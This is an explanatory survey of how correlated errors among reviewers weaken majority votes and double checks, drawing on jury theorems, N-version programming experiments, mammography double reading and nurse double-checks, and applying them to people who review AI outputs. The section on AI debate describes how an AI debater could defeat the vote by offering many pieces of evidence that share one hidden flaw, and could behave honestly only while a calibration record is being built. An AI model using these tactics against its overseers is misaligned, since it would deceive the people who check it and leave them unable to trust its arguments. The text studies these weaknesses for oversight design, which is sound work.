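The leader model assumes a particular source of dependence. In a 1992 paper, the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion holds whatever the source, as long as the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough.

A short calculation shows why an average can be sufficient. Take n voters with the same competence c and an average pairwise correlation ρ. The share of them who vote correctly has mean c and variance

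V = c(1 − c) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The majority is wrong only if this share falls from c to one half or below. A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits how often that can happen:

P(majority wrong) ≤ V / (V + (c − ½)²)

This holds for every pattern of dependence with the given average. If the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so does V, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proves much more generally that a suitably chosen voting rule converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small in large groups.

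Whether the average correlation becomes small as the panel grows depends on where the new voters come from. An organisation that keeps hiring from the same team, with the same training and screen, has no reason to expect it to fall. If the average correlation stays at some positive ρ, V never drops below ρc(1 − c). For c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.0909, the inequality then shows only that a very large panel is wrong in at most 4.9% of cases.

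For c = 0.9, the guarantee is better than a single reviewer's 10% only if ρ is below about 0.198. No general rule could allow a higher correlation, because the leader model reaches exactly this limit. Two voters who each copy the leader with probability π have an error correlation of π², so the critical value π = 4/9 gives ρ ≈ 0.198. If π is above 4/9, a large panel is no better than one reviewer.

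Kaniovski (2008) proves that positive correlation makes a majority less reliable in one class of juries with equally competent members. In that class, adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size. In a second theorem, Kaniovski identifies a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect, so reducing correlation does not always make a majority more reliable.

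Correlation between voters' errors can even make a majority vote more accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with three advisers. All three are right on 50% of questions, all three are wrong on 20%, and exactly two are right on the remaining 30%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.52. Their majority is right on 80% of questions, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same competence.

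The explanation is that two errors are enough to defeat a majority of three, so a third error on the same question costs nothing extra. In the example, errors come alone or in threes and never in twos. For three interchangeable reviewers in general,

P(majority misses) = 3 × P(two given reviewers both miss) − 2 × P(all three miss)

Fixing p and ρ also fixes the first term, so the majority fails less often when all three reviewers fail together more often. In the previous section's two models, which share p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0909, all three reviewers fail together more than twice as often under the common shock as under the beta distribution, but the majority misses 3.3% of bad cases rather than 4.5%. An organisation therefore can't judge how harmful a correlation is without knowing the approval rule. If the advisers in the example had to be unanimous before a bad case could pass, the same correlation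 would raise the failure rate from 2.7% to 20%.

### Common causes and common evidence

Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the votes are usually still not independent. They imagine a government that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents all communication between them. The economists still read the same published figures and rely on the same theories, and weather that gives people headaches may impair all of them at once. If the figures are misleading, most reasonable economists will be wrong together. Blinded review, in which reviewers give their verdicts without seeing each other's, has the same limitation.

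Their remedy is to assume that votes are independent only within a fixed problem, where the "problem" includes the correct answer and every cause the voters share. One person's vote then gives no further information about another's. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four such notions of independence and show that the right one depends on the network of causes through which people form their opinions.

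Holding more shared causes of error fixed makes it more plausible that voters err independently, but less plausible that they are better than a coin toss on every problem. A reviewer may be right on 90% of cases overall and still be wrong on most cases that share a particular misleading feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two assumptions, independence and competence, are almost never justified together.

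Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore weaken the competence assumption. They require only that competence is high more often than it is low. More exactly, for any distance from one half, problems on which competence is that far above one half must be at least as common as problems on which it is that far below. They also assume that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. They then prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, and that the probability of a correct majority approaches

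P(competence is above ½) + ½ × P(competence is exactly ½)

As a group of voters grows, its majority converges to the right answer only on problems where voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If 80% of problems are like this, and voters are more likely to be wrong on the other 20%, the majority of a very large group is right 80% of the time.

A majority vote may achieve little, as the previous section's mixture of 90% easy and 10% hard cases shows. Reviewers miss 1% of the easy cases and 91% of the hard ones.

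| Panel | Majority misses, easy and hard cases | Majority misses, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Three | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Five | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Very large | 10.0% | 0% |

Two extra reviewers remove almost all errors on the easy cases, where one reviewer makes few. On the hard cases, a majority of the three is wrong 98% of the time, compared with 91% for one reviewer. Together, these effects eliminate nearly all the value of the extra reviewers. If every reviewer had to approve, three reviewers would pass 7.5% of the bad cases, and a larger panel would pass fewer.

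The slight rise from three reviewers to five is consistent with the theorem, because this mixture violates its competence condition. Competence on hard cases is 0.09, or 0.41 below one half, and no cases have competence 0.41 above one half. If reviewers missed 9% of the easy cases instead of 1%, the condition would hold. One reviewer would then miss 17.2% of all bad cases, a majority of three 11.8% and a majority of five 10.5%. The miss rate would keep falling as reviewers were added, toward a limit of 10%.

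Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which a large group does much worse than a single voter. Each voter has a 99% chance of being right on the easy half of the problems and a 49% chance on the difficult half. One voter is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because its majority almost always gets the difficult half wrong. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, because 49% is so close to one half. A majority of three is still right about 74% of the time, and even a thousand voters would be right on more than 60% of problems. For a review panel of ordinary size, cases that mislead nearly everyone are a much greater danger than cases on which people do slightly worse than chance.

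Ladha had derived a similar model in 1993 by assuming only that voters are interchangeable, so that the probability of any pattern of correct and incorrect votes stays the same if the voters swap places. If the supply of such voters is unlimited, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that their votes follow a mixture model exactly. Ladha then proved that a majority does at least as well as one voter if competence follows certain distributions, including any beta distribution with a mean above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem covers these distributions as special cases.

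Reviewers of AI systems often work from the same record. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the last common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the last common cause is usually a body of evidence that every juror has seen. The jurors' votes can then be independent given the evidence, but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence. Additional jurors make it more certain that the panel reads the evidence as most people would, but they cannot correct evidence that would mislead most people, such as the approval screen that cuts off long commands.

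### The effective number of reviewers

The variance formula used above also leads to a popular summary of dependence. The average of m independent verdicts has variance c(1 − c)/m. Setting this equal to V gives the *effective number of reviewers*, the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would vary as much as that of the actual panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of reviewers n grows, the effective number of independent reviewers approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between reviewers' errors. With ρ = 0.0909, five reviewers count as 3.7 independent ones, ten count as 5.5, and no number of reviewers counts as more than 11. With ρ = 0.2, the ceiling is 5. At the correlation of about 0.44 inferred for the panel of nine AI judges, the nine count as about two.

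Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler's 1985 paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* derives the same formula for experts who each estimate an unknown quantity. It assumes that the experts' errors follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair. Combining n such estimates is then as informative as combining n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of experts is no more informative than two independent ones.

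The result is exact for that problem because variances and correlations fully describe a joint normal distribution with known means. For approvals and rejections, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often three or more reviewers miss the same case, as the two models with the same p and ρ showed. The effective number describes the spread of an average, so it is useful for judging how precisely a panel's approval rate or mean score has been estimated, but it is not the number of chances the panel has to catch a bad case.

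People may still be tempted to put it into the product rule in place of k. The table shows the result for p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0909.

| Reviewers | Effective number | 0.1 to that power | Joint failure, beta distribution | Joint failure, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.0029 | 0.0045 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

For five reviewers, the corrected product is less than half the true value under the beta distribution and about a fiftieth of it under the common shock. It may be more dangerous than the plain product rule because it appears to account for dependence. An organisation that knows it has assumed independence may distrust the answer.

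In a simulation by Sasahara and colleagues, joint failure was far more common than the product of the individual failure probabilities, even when the correlation seemed modest. The simulation had 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. On every question, each adviser received a random score, partly shared with the others and partly their own, and erred if the score crossed a threshold. With a correlation of 0.2 between the scores, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, which is about 10,000 times as often as the one in twenty million that independence predicts. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 66.

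The advisers are simulated, and the size of the effect depends on the assumed normal distribution of their scores as well as on the correlation. The 0.2 is the correlation between their hidden scores. The correlation between their errors, which is the measure used so far, is only about 0.12, and this gives the 14 advisers an effective number of about 5.5. Raising their error rate of 0.3 to this power gives 0.0013, more than twice the simulated rate of 0.0005. The shortcut is therefore too pessimistic here, although it was too optimistic for the panel of five.

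## Errors on the same hard cases

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for almost anyone with their training. Researchers have to measure how much this matters in practice, because formulas show only how much it could matter. The best evidence comes from a 1980s software experiment and the records of Dutch breast cancer screening. In both, several people did the same task, and researchers could later check which cases each person got wrong.

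### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Eckhardt and Lee modelled a kind of voting software that engineers call N-version programming. Its supporters assumed that versions written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had rewritten to remove ambiguities that came up in an earlier experiment. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each version had to pass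 a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. The researchers then ran every version on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

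The tenfold excess counts inputs on which any two or more of the 27 programs failed, so it does not show how a small panel would perform. The table shows this for pairs and trios, using the published counts of how many programs failed on each input. Its figures are per million inputs, averaged over all possible pairs or trios.

| Event | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions both fail | 0.36 | 13 |
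| At least two of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three fail | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

The product rule's estimate is too low by a factor of about 36 for two versions and about 7,000 for three. The error correlation between two randomly chosen versions is only about 0.02, but it matters here because each version fails so rarely. For reviewers who each miss 10% of bad cases, the same correlation would be nearly negligible.

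Some pairs shared far more failures than average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Points on a line form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer who tested the angle forgot about 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

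Programs with the same fault can still fail on different inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs also made both fail on the same inputs. To learn how often its reviewers fail together, an organisation therefore has to count the cases they both miss, not just check whether they make the same kinds of mistake.

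### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used "classroom programmers" and a casual development process, tested the versions too little and chosen too small a problem. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and identical faults were rare in their own experiments.

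Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiments had not tested independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code, but a voting system is affected by whether versions fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, in which independence was also rejected. One of the critics had taken part in that experiment, and its development method was close to the one UCLA favoured.

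The criticism about students has some merit, since professionals might make fewer or different mistakes. But experience did not clearly prevent shared failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a version whose failures coincided with those of a version written by a student with no professional experience.

Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this particular program, but part of the dispute was about a broader claim they had not made. They said explicitly that N-version programming might still be useful, and their data support that. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. That is a nineteenfold improvement, although independent failures would have given an improvement of more than six-hundredfold. Littlewood and colleagues report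 that multiple versions were more reliable on average than single ones in every controlled experiment they know of. They also warn that some trios in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average does not guarantee an improvement in a particular system.

The question has become practical again because, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so easy to write that people have started to experiment with many implementations of the same specification.

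### What makes a case hard

Eckhardt and Lee's mixture model is one explanation for these shared failures. In the model, θ is the share of the pool that would fail on a given case. Later researchers call θ the *difficulty function*.

One reviewer's miss is evidence that the case is a hard one, which raises the probability that a second reviewer will miss it as well:

P(second misses, given that the first has missed) = p + (variance of θ)/p

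Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary programs that receive five kinds of input. One kind makes up 99% of inputs and never causes a failure. On the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs overall. But when one program fails, a second fails on the same input 64% of the time. Both therefore fail on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

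How difficult a case is depends on who reviews it, how they learned the work and what tools they use, as well as on the case itself, so a case that baffles one profession may be routine for another. Working far apart is not enough to change which cases people find hard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities 3,000 miles apart wrote versions of the same program, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

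Knight and Leveson suggested another explanation for the large share of common faults. Perhaps programmers make many individual slips, but compilers and tests catch most of those and leave the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, checking made the programs' faults more alike than they were at first.

Something similar could happen to AI outputs before reviewers see them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reviewers miss 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones. If an AI system produces 900 easy and 100 hard bad outputs, three such reviewers who must all approve let about 75 through. The developer then trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts, which eliminates 90% of the easy bad outputs but none of the hard ones. Only 190 bad outputs remain, and about 75 still get through. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but each now misses 48% of bad outputs instead of 10%, and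 the panel's joint failure rate has risen from 7.5% to about 40%. An organisation that still used the old 10% miss rate in the product rule would expect a joint failure rate of 0.1%.

### People who find different things hard

How hard a case is depends on the pool a reviewer comes from, so an organisation can try to draw its reviewers from pools that struggle with different cases. Littlewood and Miller showed for programs, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that the probability of joint failure is lower than the product of the separate failure probabilities if the two pools' difficulties have negative covariance, meaning that cases that are hard for one pool tend to be easy for the other.

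A reviewer with different weaknesses can be worth adding even if they are worse on average. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and two reviewers each miss 1% of the easy cases and 91% of the hard ones. Each misses 10% overall, and 8.3% of cases get past both. The second is then replaced by someone from another field who misses 25% of the easy cases but only 20% of the hard ones, or 24.5% overall, more than twice the previous reviewer's rate. Yet only 2.0% of cases get past both reviewers in the new pair, slightly less than the 2.5% given by multiplying their miss rates.

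However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different method may be so unreliable that it does more harm than good, even if its worst failures occur on different cases. To choose correctly, an organisation would need to know how well each kind of reviewer does on each kind of case, and it seldom will.

Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system fails only if every version fails, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. If every reviewer must approve, a panel of five drawn from three professions should therefore have two members from each of two professions and one from the third. Under majority voting, however, mixing methods can make a panel of three worse.

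Negative covariance is hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Using different methods should still help, but the product of the failure probabilities remains an optimistic estimate.

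Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the theory from software to redundant systems in general. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the covariance formula to a radiologist who reads mammograms with a computer's help. Strigini and his coauthors distinguish two benefits of a second check. Repeating a task catches random lapses, no matter who repeats it. Catching systematic errors requires a checker who is good at the cases the first one finds hard, and such a checker could be very useful even if much weaker on most other cases.

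### Two radiologists and the same mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers a rare chance to measure how often people fail together. Two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and follow-up over the next two years reveals most of the cancers they missed. Here, a woman with cancer is a bad case, and a radiologist who decides not to refer her for further tests has missed it. If one positive reading is enough for a referral, a cancer gets through screening only when both radiologists miss it, just as a bad case gets past a panel that requires unanimous approval only when every reviewer misses it.

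Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 screening mammograms that eight radiologists read in pairs in the southern Netherlands. The women had 770 cancers, including those found during follow-up. The first readers found 492 of them, or 63.9%. If the second readers had the same miss rate and failed independently, the pairs would have found 87.0%. If every positive reading counts as a referral, the pairs actually found 530, or 68.8%.

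Both radiologists missed the same 240 cancers (31.2%), compared with an expected 100 (13.0%) if their errors were independent. This gives an error correlation of about 0.79. The second radiologist found only 38 (14%) of the 278 cancers that the first had missed, but would presumably have found about 64% of all cancers as a first reader. The expected figure and the correlation assume that second readers missed cancers at the same overall rate as first readers. The study does not report the second readers' rate, but the assumption is reasonable because the same eight people took both roles.

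Two features of the study exaggerate the correlation. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but tried not to look at it before deciding, and any influence would have made their verdicts more alike. Some of the 770 cancers were also not visible at the time of screening. A tumour that began to grow a year later counts as a miss for both radiologists, although neither could have found it.

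Invisible cancers cannot account for the whole result. The two radiologists' errors could have been independent only if about 237 of the 240 cancers they both missed were invisible. But the radiographers, the technicians who take the X-rays, also read every mammogram, and they marked 62 of those 240 as suspicious. Among the 592 cancers that at least one radiologist or radiographer noticed, the first radiologist missed 100 and both radiologists missed 62, whereas independence predicts 17 shared misses. The correlation is still about 0.54, which is probably an underestimate because the calculation leaves out any visible cancers that everyone overlooked.

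The radiographers' results also fit the idea that people from another profession catch different things. A second radiologist found 38 cancers that the first had missed, while a pair of radiographers found 87. Some of that gain came from the radiographers' greater readiness to refer. They would have raised the number of women referred to 2,076, compared with 1,473 with a second radiologist. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training, because there were two radiographers and only one second radiologist. The choice of second radiologist mattered as well. Under the programme's usual procedure, in which the radiologists discussed their disagreements, the second reading added 37 cancers, and two breast specialists found 25 of them.

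The test is cleaner when the second radiologist cannot see the first one's verdict. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 digital mammograms from the same part of the country, which 13 radiologists read this way. Of 866 cancers, the first reader found 616 and the second found 82 more. Another six turned up when a supervisor reviewed cases that the technicians had marked. The remaining 162 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round.

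| | Duijm and colleagues | Coolen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could the second reader see the first verdict? | Yes, but tried not to look | No |
| Cancers missed by the first reader | 36.1% | 28.9% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Missed by both, observed | 31.2% | 19.4% |
| Error correlation | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The correlation is lower in the blinded study but still large, again assuming equal miss rates. Blinding may explain part of the difference. But the second programme also used digital images instead of film, and its first readers recalled 3.0% of women instead of 1.2%, so the two studies cannot show how much of the difference is due to blinding.

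The blinded result also depends more on how many cancers were invisible at screening. The correlation falls to about 0.38 if half of the interval cancers were invisible, and disappears if nearly all of them were. It seems unlikely that nearly all were invisible, given how many overlooked cancers the radiographers noticed in the earlier study, but the blinded study alone cannot rule it out. The blinded study also did not remove every shared influence, because both radiologists could see whether the technician would have recalled the woman.

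These correlations should not be used as estimates for people who check AI outputs, because mammograms are a single kind of image, fewer than one in a hundred shows a cancer, and the readers all do the same specialised job. The direction of the result probably does carry over. A second reviewer with the same training is least useful on the cases the first one missed, which are the only cases where a second reviewer is needed. The danger may be greater with AI because, unlike a tumour, an AI system may have learned which arguments people accept.

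### Systematic human error in AI debate

*Debate* is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments until they have narrowed the disagreement to smaller questions that a human can judge. The method therefore depends on people answering those smaller questions correctly.

In a 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Random errors are manageable because one can ask people the same question several times and combine their answers. This fails if the question misleads nearly everyone (θ close to 1, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms), because additional judges will mostly give the same wrong answer.

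The post suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. In its modified debate, one AI system, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a rule that rejects human answers on up to that fraction of questions, and replace the rejected answers with whatever he likes. He can therefore overturn any argument that depends on a single human judgement. To win, Alice needs an argument that would survive whichever answers were wrong, such as one with several lines of support that do not all depend on the same kind of judgement. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

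It is unclear which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they usually face, but trained debaters do not ask ordinary questions. If debaters learn to steer the debate toward that 1%, the human judge could be wrong almost every time even though the assumption is true. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

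A rule that covers every possible question is also far too large to write down, so the post proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking this copy, afresh each time, whether to reject a particular answer. Researchers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves open how to avoid this.

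Readers of the post raised two further objections. One reader asked how to measure ε for questions that have no known correct answers. The reply was that teams of experts could spend much more time on some of the questions to produce better answers for comparison. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this second method "isn't amazing", as it would set the safety margin by what still allows useful progress rather than by how often people are wrong.

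The other objection was that the protocol might reject too much. If only a few human answers bear on a question, Bob could overturn all of them and stay within his limit, so Alice would lose even when she was right. The protocol would then protect against shared human error but block many good cases, like a panel in which any member can veto.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one of the guarantees relies on a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for each smaller claim. The designers acknowledge that questions to the human judge cannot verify this independence. A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, describes how an AI system could exploit that gap by offering many pieces of evidence that all rest on one hidden flaw. This is the common-shock model with a shock that the AI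 causes deliberately. Each piece would have the expected error rate when checked alone, but extra evidence would not make the vote more reliable. The author is a newcomer who asked specialists to check the argument, but the calculation is correct and does not depend on the details of the protocol.

The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality to put an upper bound on how often the majority could be wrong. If the bound is too high, the judge should not rely on the vote. This method needs a long record of debates with known answers. An AI system that expected the check could present honest evidence while that record was being built.

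## Reviewers who see or rely on one another

Two radiologists who read a mammogram without seeing each other's verdicts still miss many of the same cancers. When reviewers know about each other, they may also copy a verdict they can see, or work less hard because someone else is checking. Copying makes misses coincide but can leave each reviewer's own miss rate unchanged. Reduced effort raises that rate, so an organisation that tested its reviewers one at a time would use too low a value of p in the product rule.

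### Copying a visible verdict

The opinion-leader model from jury theory also fits a panel of two, with the first reviewer as the leader. If the second copies the first one's verdict with probability π, then

P(M₁ and M₂) = p × (π + (1 − π)p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems (p = 0.1) and the second copies one verdict in twenty from the first, the chance that both miss a problem rises from 1% to about 1.45%. If the second copies half of the verdicts, it rises to 5.5%. The second reviewer's miss rate stays at 10% in both cases, so individual performance records would not reveal the copying.

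When every reviewer must approve, copying makes joint failure more likely only if reviewers copy approvals. A copied rejection can't let a bad case through, because the first rejection has already blocked it.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for copying in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. The data came from CO-OPS, a trial designed to study fatigue. At these centres, two readers examined each woman's mammograms, and if they disagreed about recalling her for tests, a third reader or a group decided. For 34% of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered".

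When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's verdict and 69.8% of the time if they could not. Blinded second readers therefore disagreed with about 30% of these recalls, and second readers who could see the verdict disagreed about one-sixth less often. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader's recall rate was virtually the same with the verdict visible (2.32%) as without it (2.33%).

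So the English readers seem to have copied recalls, which correspond to rejections on a review panel. This led to extra false alarms, because a copied recall skips the arbitration that a disagreement would have triggered. Centres finally recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first reader's verdict and 3.96% when the second reader could not. Of the women recalled, 20.6% and 22.1% had cancer, respectively. The cancer detection rates were 0.86% and 0.88% of all women screened, a difference that chance could explain.

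The lack of a difference after a "no recall" verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about three in 1,000 of the women whom the first reader did not recall had a cancer that came to light at screening or in the next three years. If second readers had deferred to the first on exactly those women, the overall figure of 2.3% would barely have changed. The published totals also allow a count of cancers, which is a better test. Of the cancers the first reader did not detect, the second reading and arbitration found 27% when the second reader was blinded (289 of 1,057) and 29% when they were not (584 of 2,020). These figures show no sign that visible verdicts led to more shared misses.

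These comparisons are between centres that chose their own procedures. Fourteen centres almost always blinded the second reader, 23 almost never did, and six did some of each. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09% against 5.35%, and copying cannot explain that difference because they gave their verdicts first. Perhaps the centres that blinded second readers had more experienced staff, or first readers were more cautious when they knew a colleague would see their answer. In the six mixed centres, with 179,573 women, blinding was still associated with a lower recall rate. Differences between centres are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but nobody assigned the women at random in those six centres either.

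A screening programme in the southern Netherlands came closer to an experiment. It alternated between blinded and non-blinded reading every month for two years, covering 87,487 mammograms. Cooper and colleagues cite its main result, that screening found 83% of the cancers with blinding and 76% without. The pairs therefore missed 17% and 24%, so joint failure was almost a third lower with blinding. But the referral rate was also higher with blinding, at 3.3% compared with 2.8%.

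In the Dutch programme, one positive reading was enough for a referral, so a second reader who copied a positive verdict did not change the outcome. The most natural explanation for the extra missed cancers is that second readers copied negative verdicts, which is the kind of copying that makes a panel less reliable when all its members must approve. The statistical evidence is mixed, because the difference in the share of cancers found was significant but the difference in the number found per 1,000 women (7.4 and 6.5) was not. The result is still better evidence on copied approvals than the English data, because blinding depended on the calendar. It also separates the effect of blinding from that of the change to digital images, which the comparison of Duijm and colleagues with Coolen and colleagues could not do.

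To estimate the effect of arbitration, the Dutch team later had a randomly assigned third reader review each disagreement and decide whether the woman should have been recalled. With those decisions, the programme would have found 76% of cancers with blinding and 72.7% without, so arbitration would have cut the advantage of blinding by more than half. The third reader overruled some second readers who had been right. An organisation that blinds its reviewers of AI outputs and then has a manager settle every disagreement could lose part of the benefit in the same way.

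### Double-checks by nurses

Software can hide one radiologist's verdict from another, but in many other workplaces two reviewers' independence depends on what they say to each other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of the common hospital rule that two nurses must verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. Estimates of how often nurses follow the rule ranged from about 50% of doses to almost 100%. Evidence on whether the second check reduces errors was mixed.

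One of the studies took place in a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's written policy required the second check to be independent. The nurses were not to tell each other anything about the medicine that might suggest the answer, and a flow chart set out each nurse's steps. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

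The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but the first nurse almost always prompted the second, for example by naming the drug.

| Kind of check, where policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Prompted by the first nurse | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double-check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. So the study found no significant benefit, though it can't exclude a moderate one. It also can't show whether independent checks work, since the observers saw so few of them.

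For another 1,577 doses, the double-check was optional. Nurses asked for one for about a quarter of them, and the odds of an error were then 29% lower, a significant difference. Nearly all of these checks were prompted too, so prompting does not always make a second person useless. People may use a colleague better when they have a real doubt. But the nurses who asked for an optional check were also less likely to be multitasking, and the adjustment may not have removed every such difference.

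A reviewer can also talk a colleague out of a correct concern, so that both miss the error. In a simulation with planted errors, researchers assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Double checking helped overall, though the numbers are small. But in some of the double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them. Rank may add to the problem, since Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

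McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched for quantitative studies of double-checking outside healthcare and found only nine (*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, 2023).

Nurses usually check a medicine side by side, with the first waiting for the second to finish. People who review AI outputs can more easily work apart, and software can hide the first verdict, so an organisation need not end up with only 1% of its checks independent. But a reviewer who passes on a case with the note "looks fine, I only fixed the formatting" has prompted the next reviewer, just as the nurses did. The log would show two approvals whether or not the first reviewer had prompted the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that hospital studies often have this weakness, because they count any recorded second check as adherence, however well it was done.

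### Working less because someone else is checking

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they alone are responsible for, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Reviewers can do this even when they can't see each other's verdicts, as long as they know a colleague is doing the same work.

In a 2016 experiment reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, operate a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and supervise an automatic controller at the same time. In each of 144 trials, the controller displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify this fully, a participant had to click on two raw data readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the trial passed.

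One group did everything alone. Participants in the other group believed that they shared the supervision task with the person at the next workstation, behind a partition. They were told not to talk to each other. They were also told that their partner would not see what they had found and that only the team's performance would count.

People who worked alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each verified 85. The gap widened during the session because people working alone began checking slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Two partners together covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

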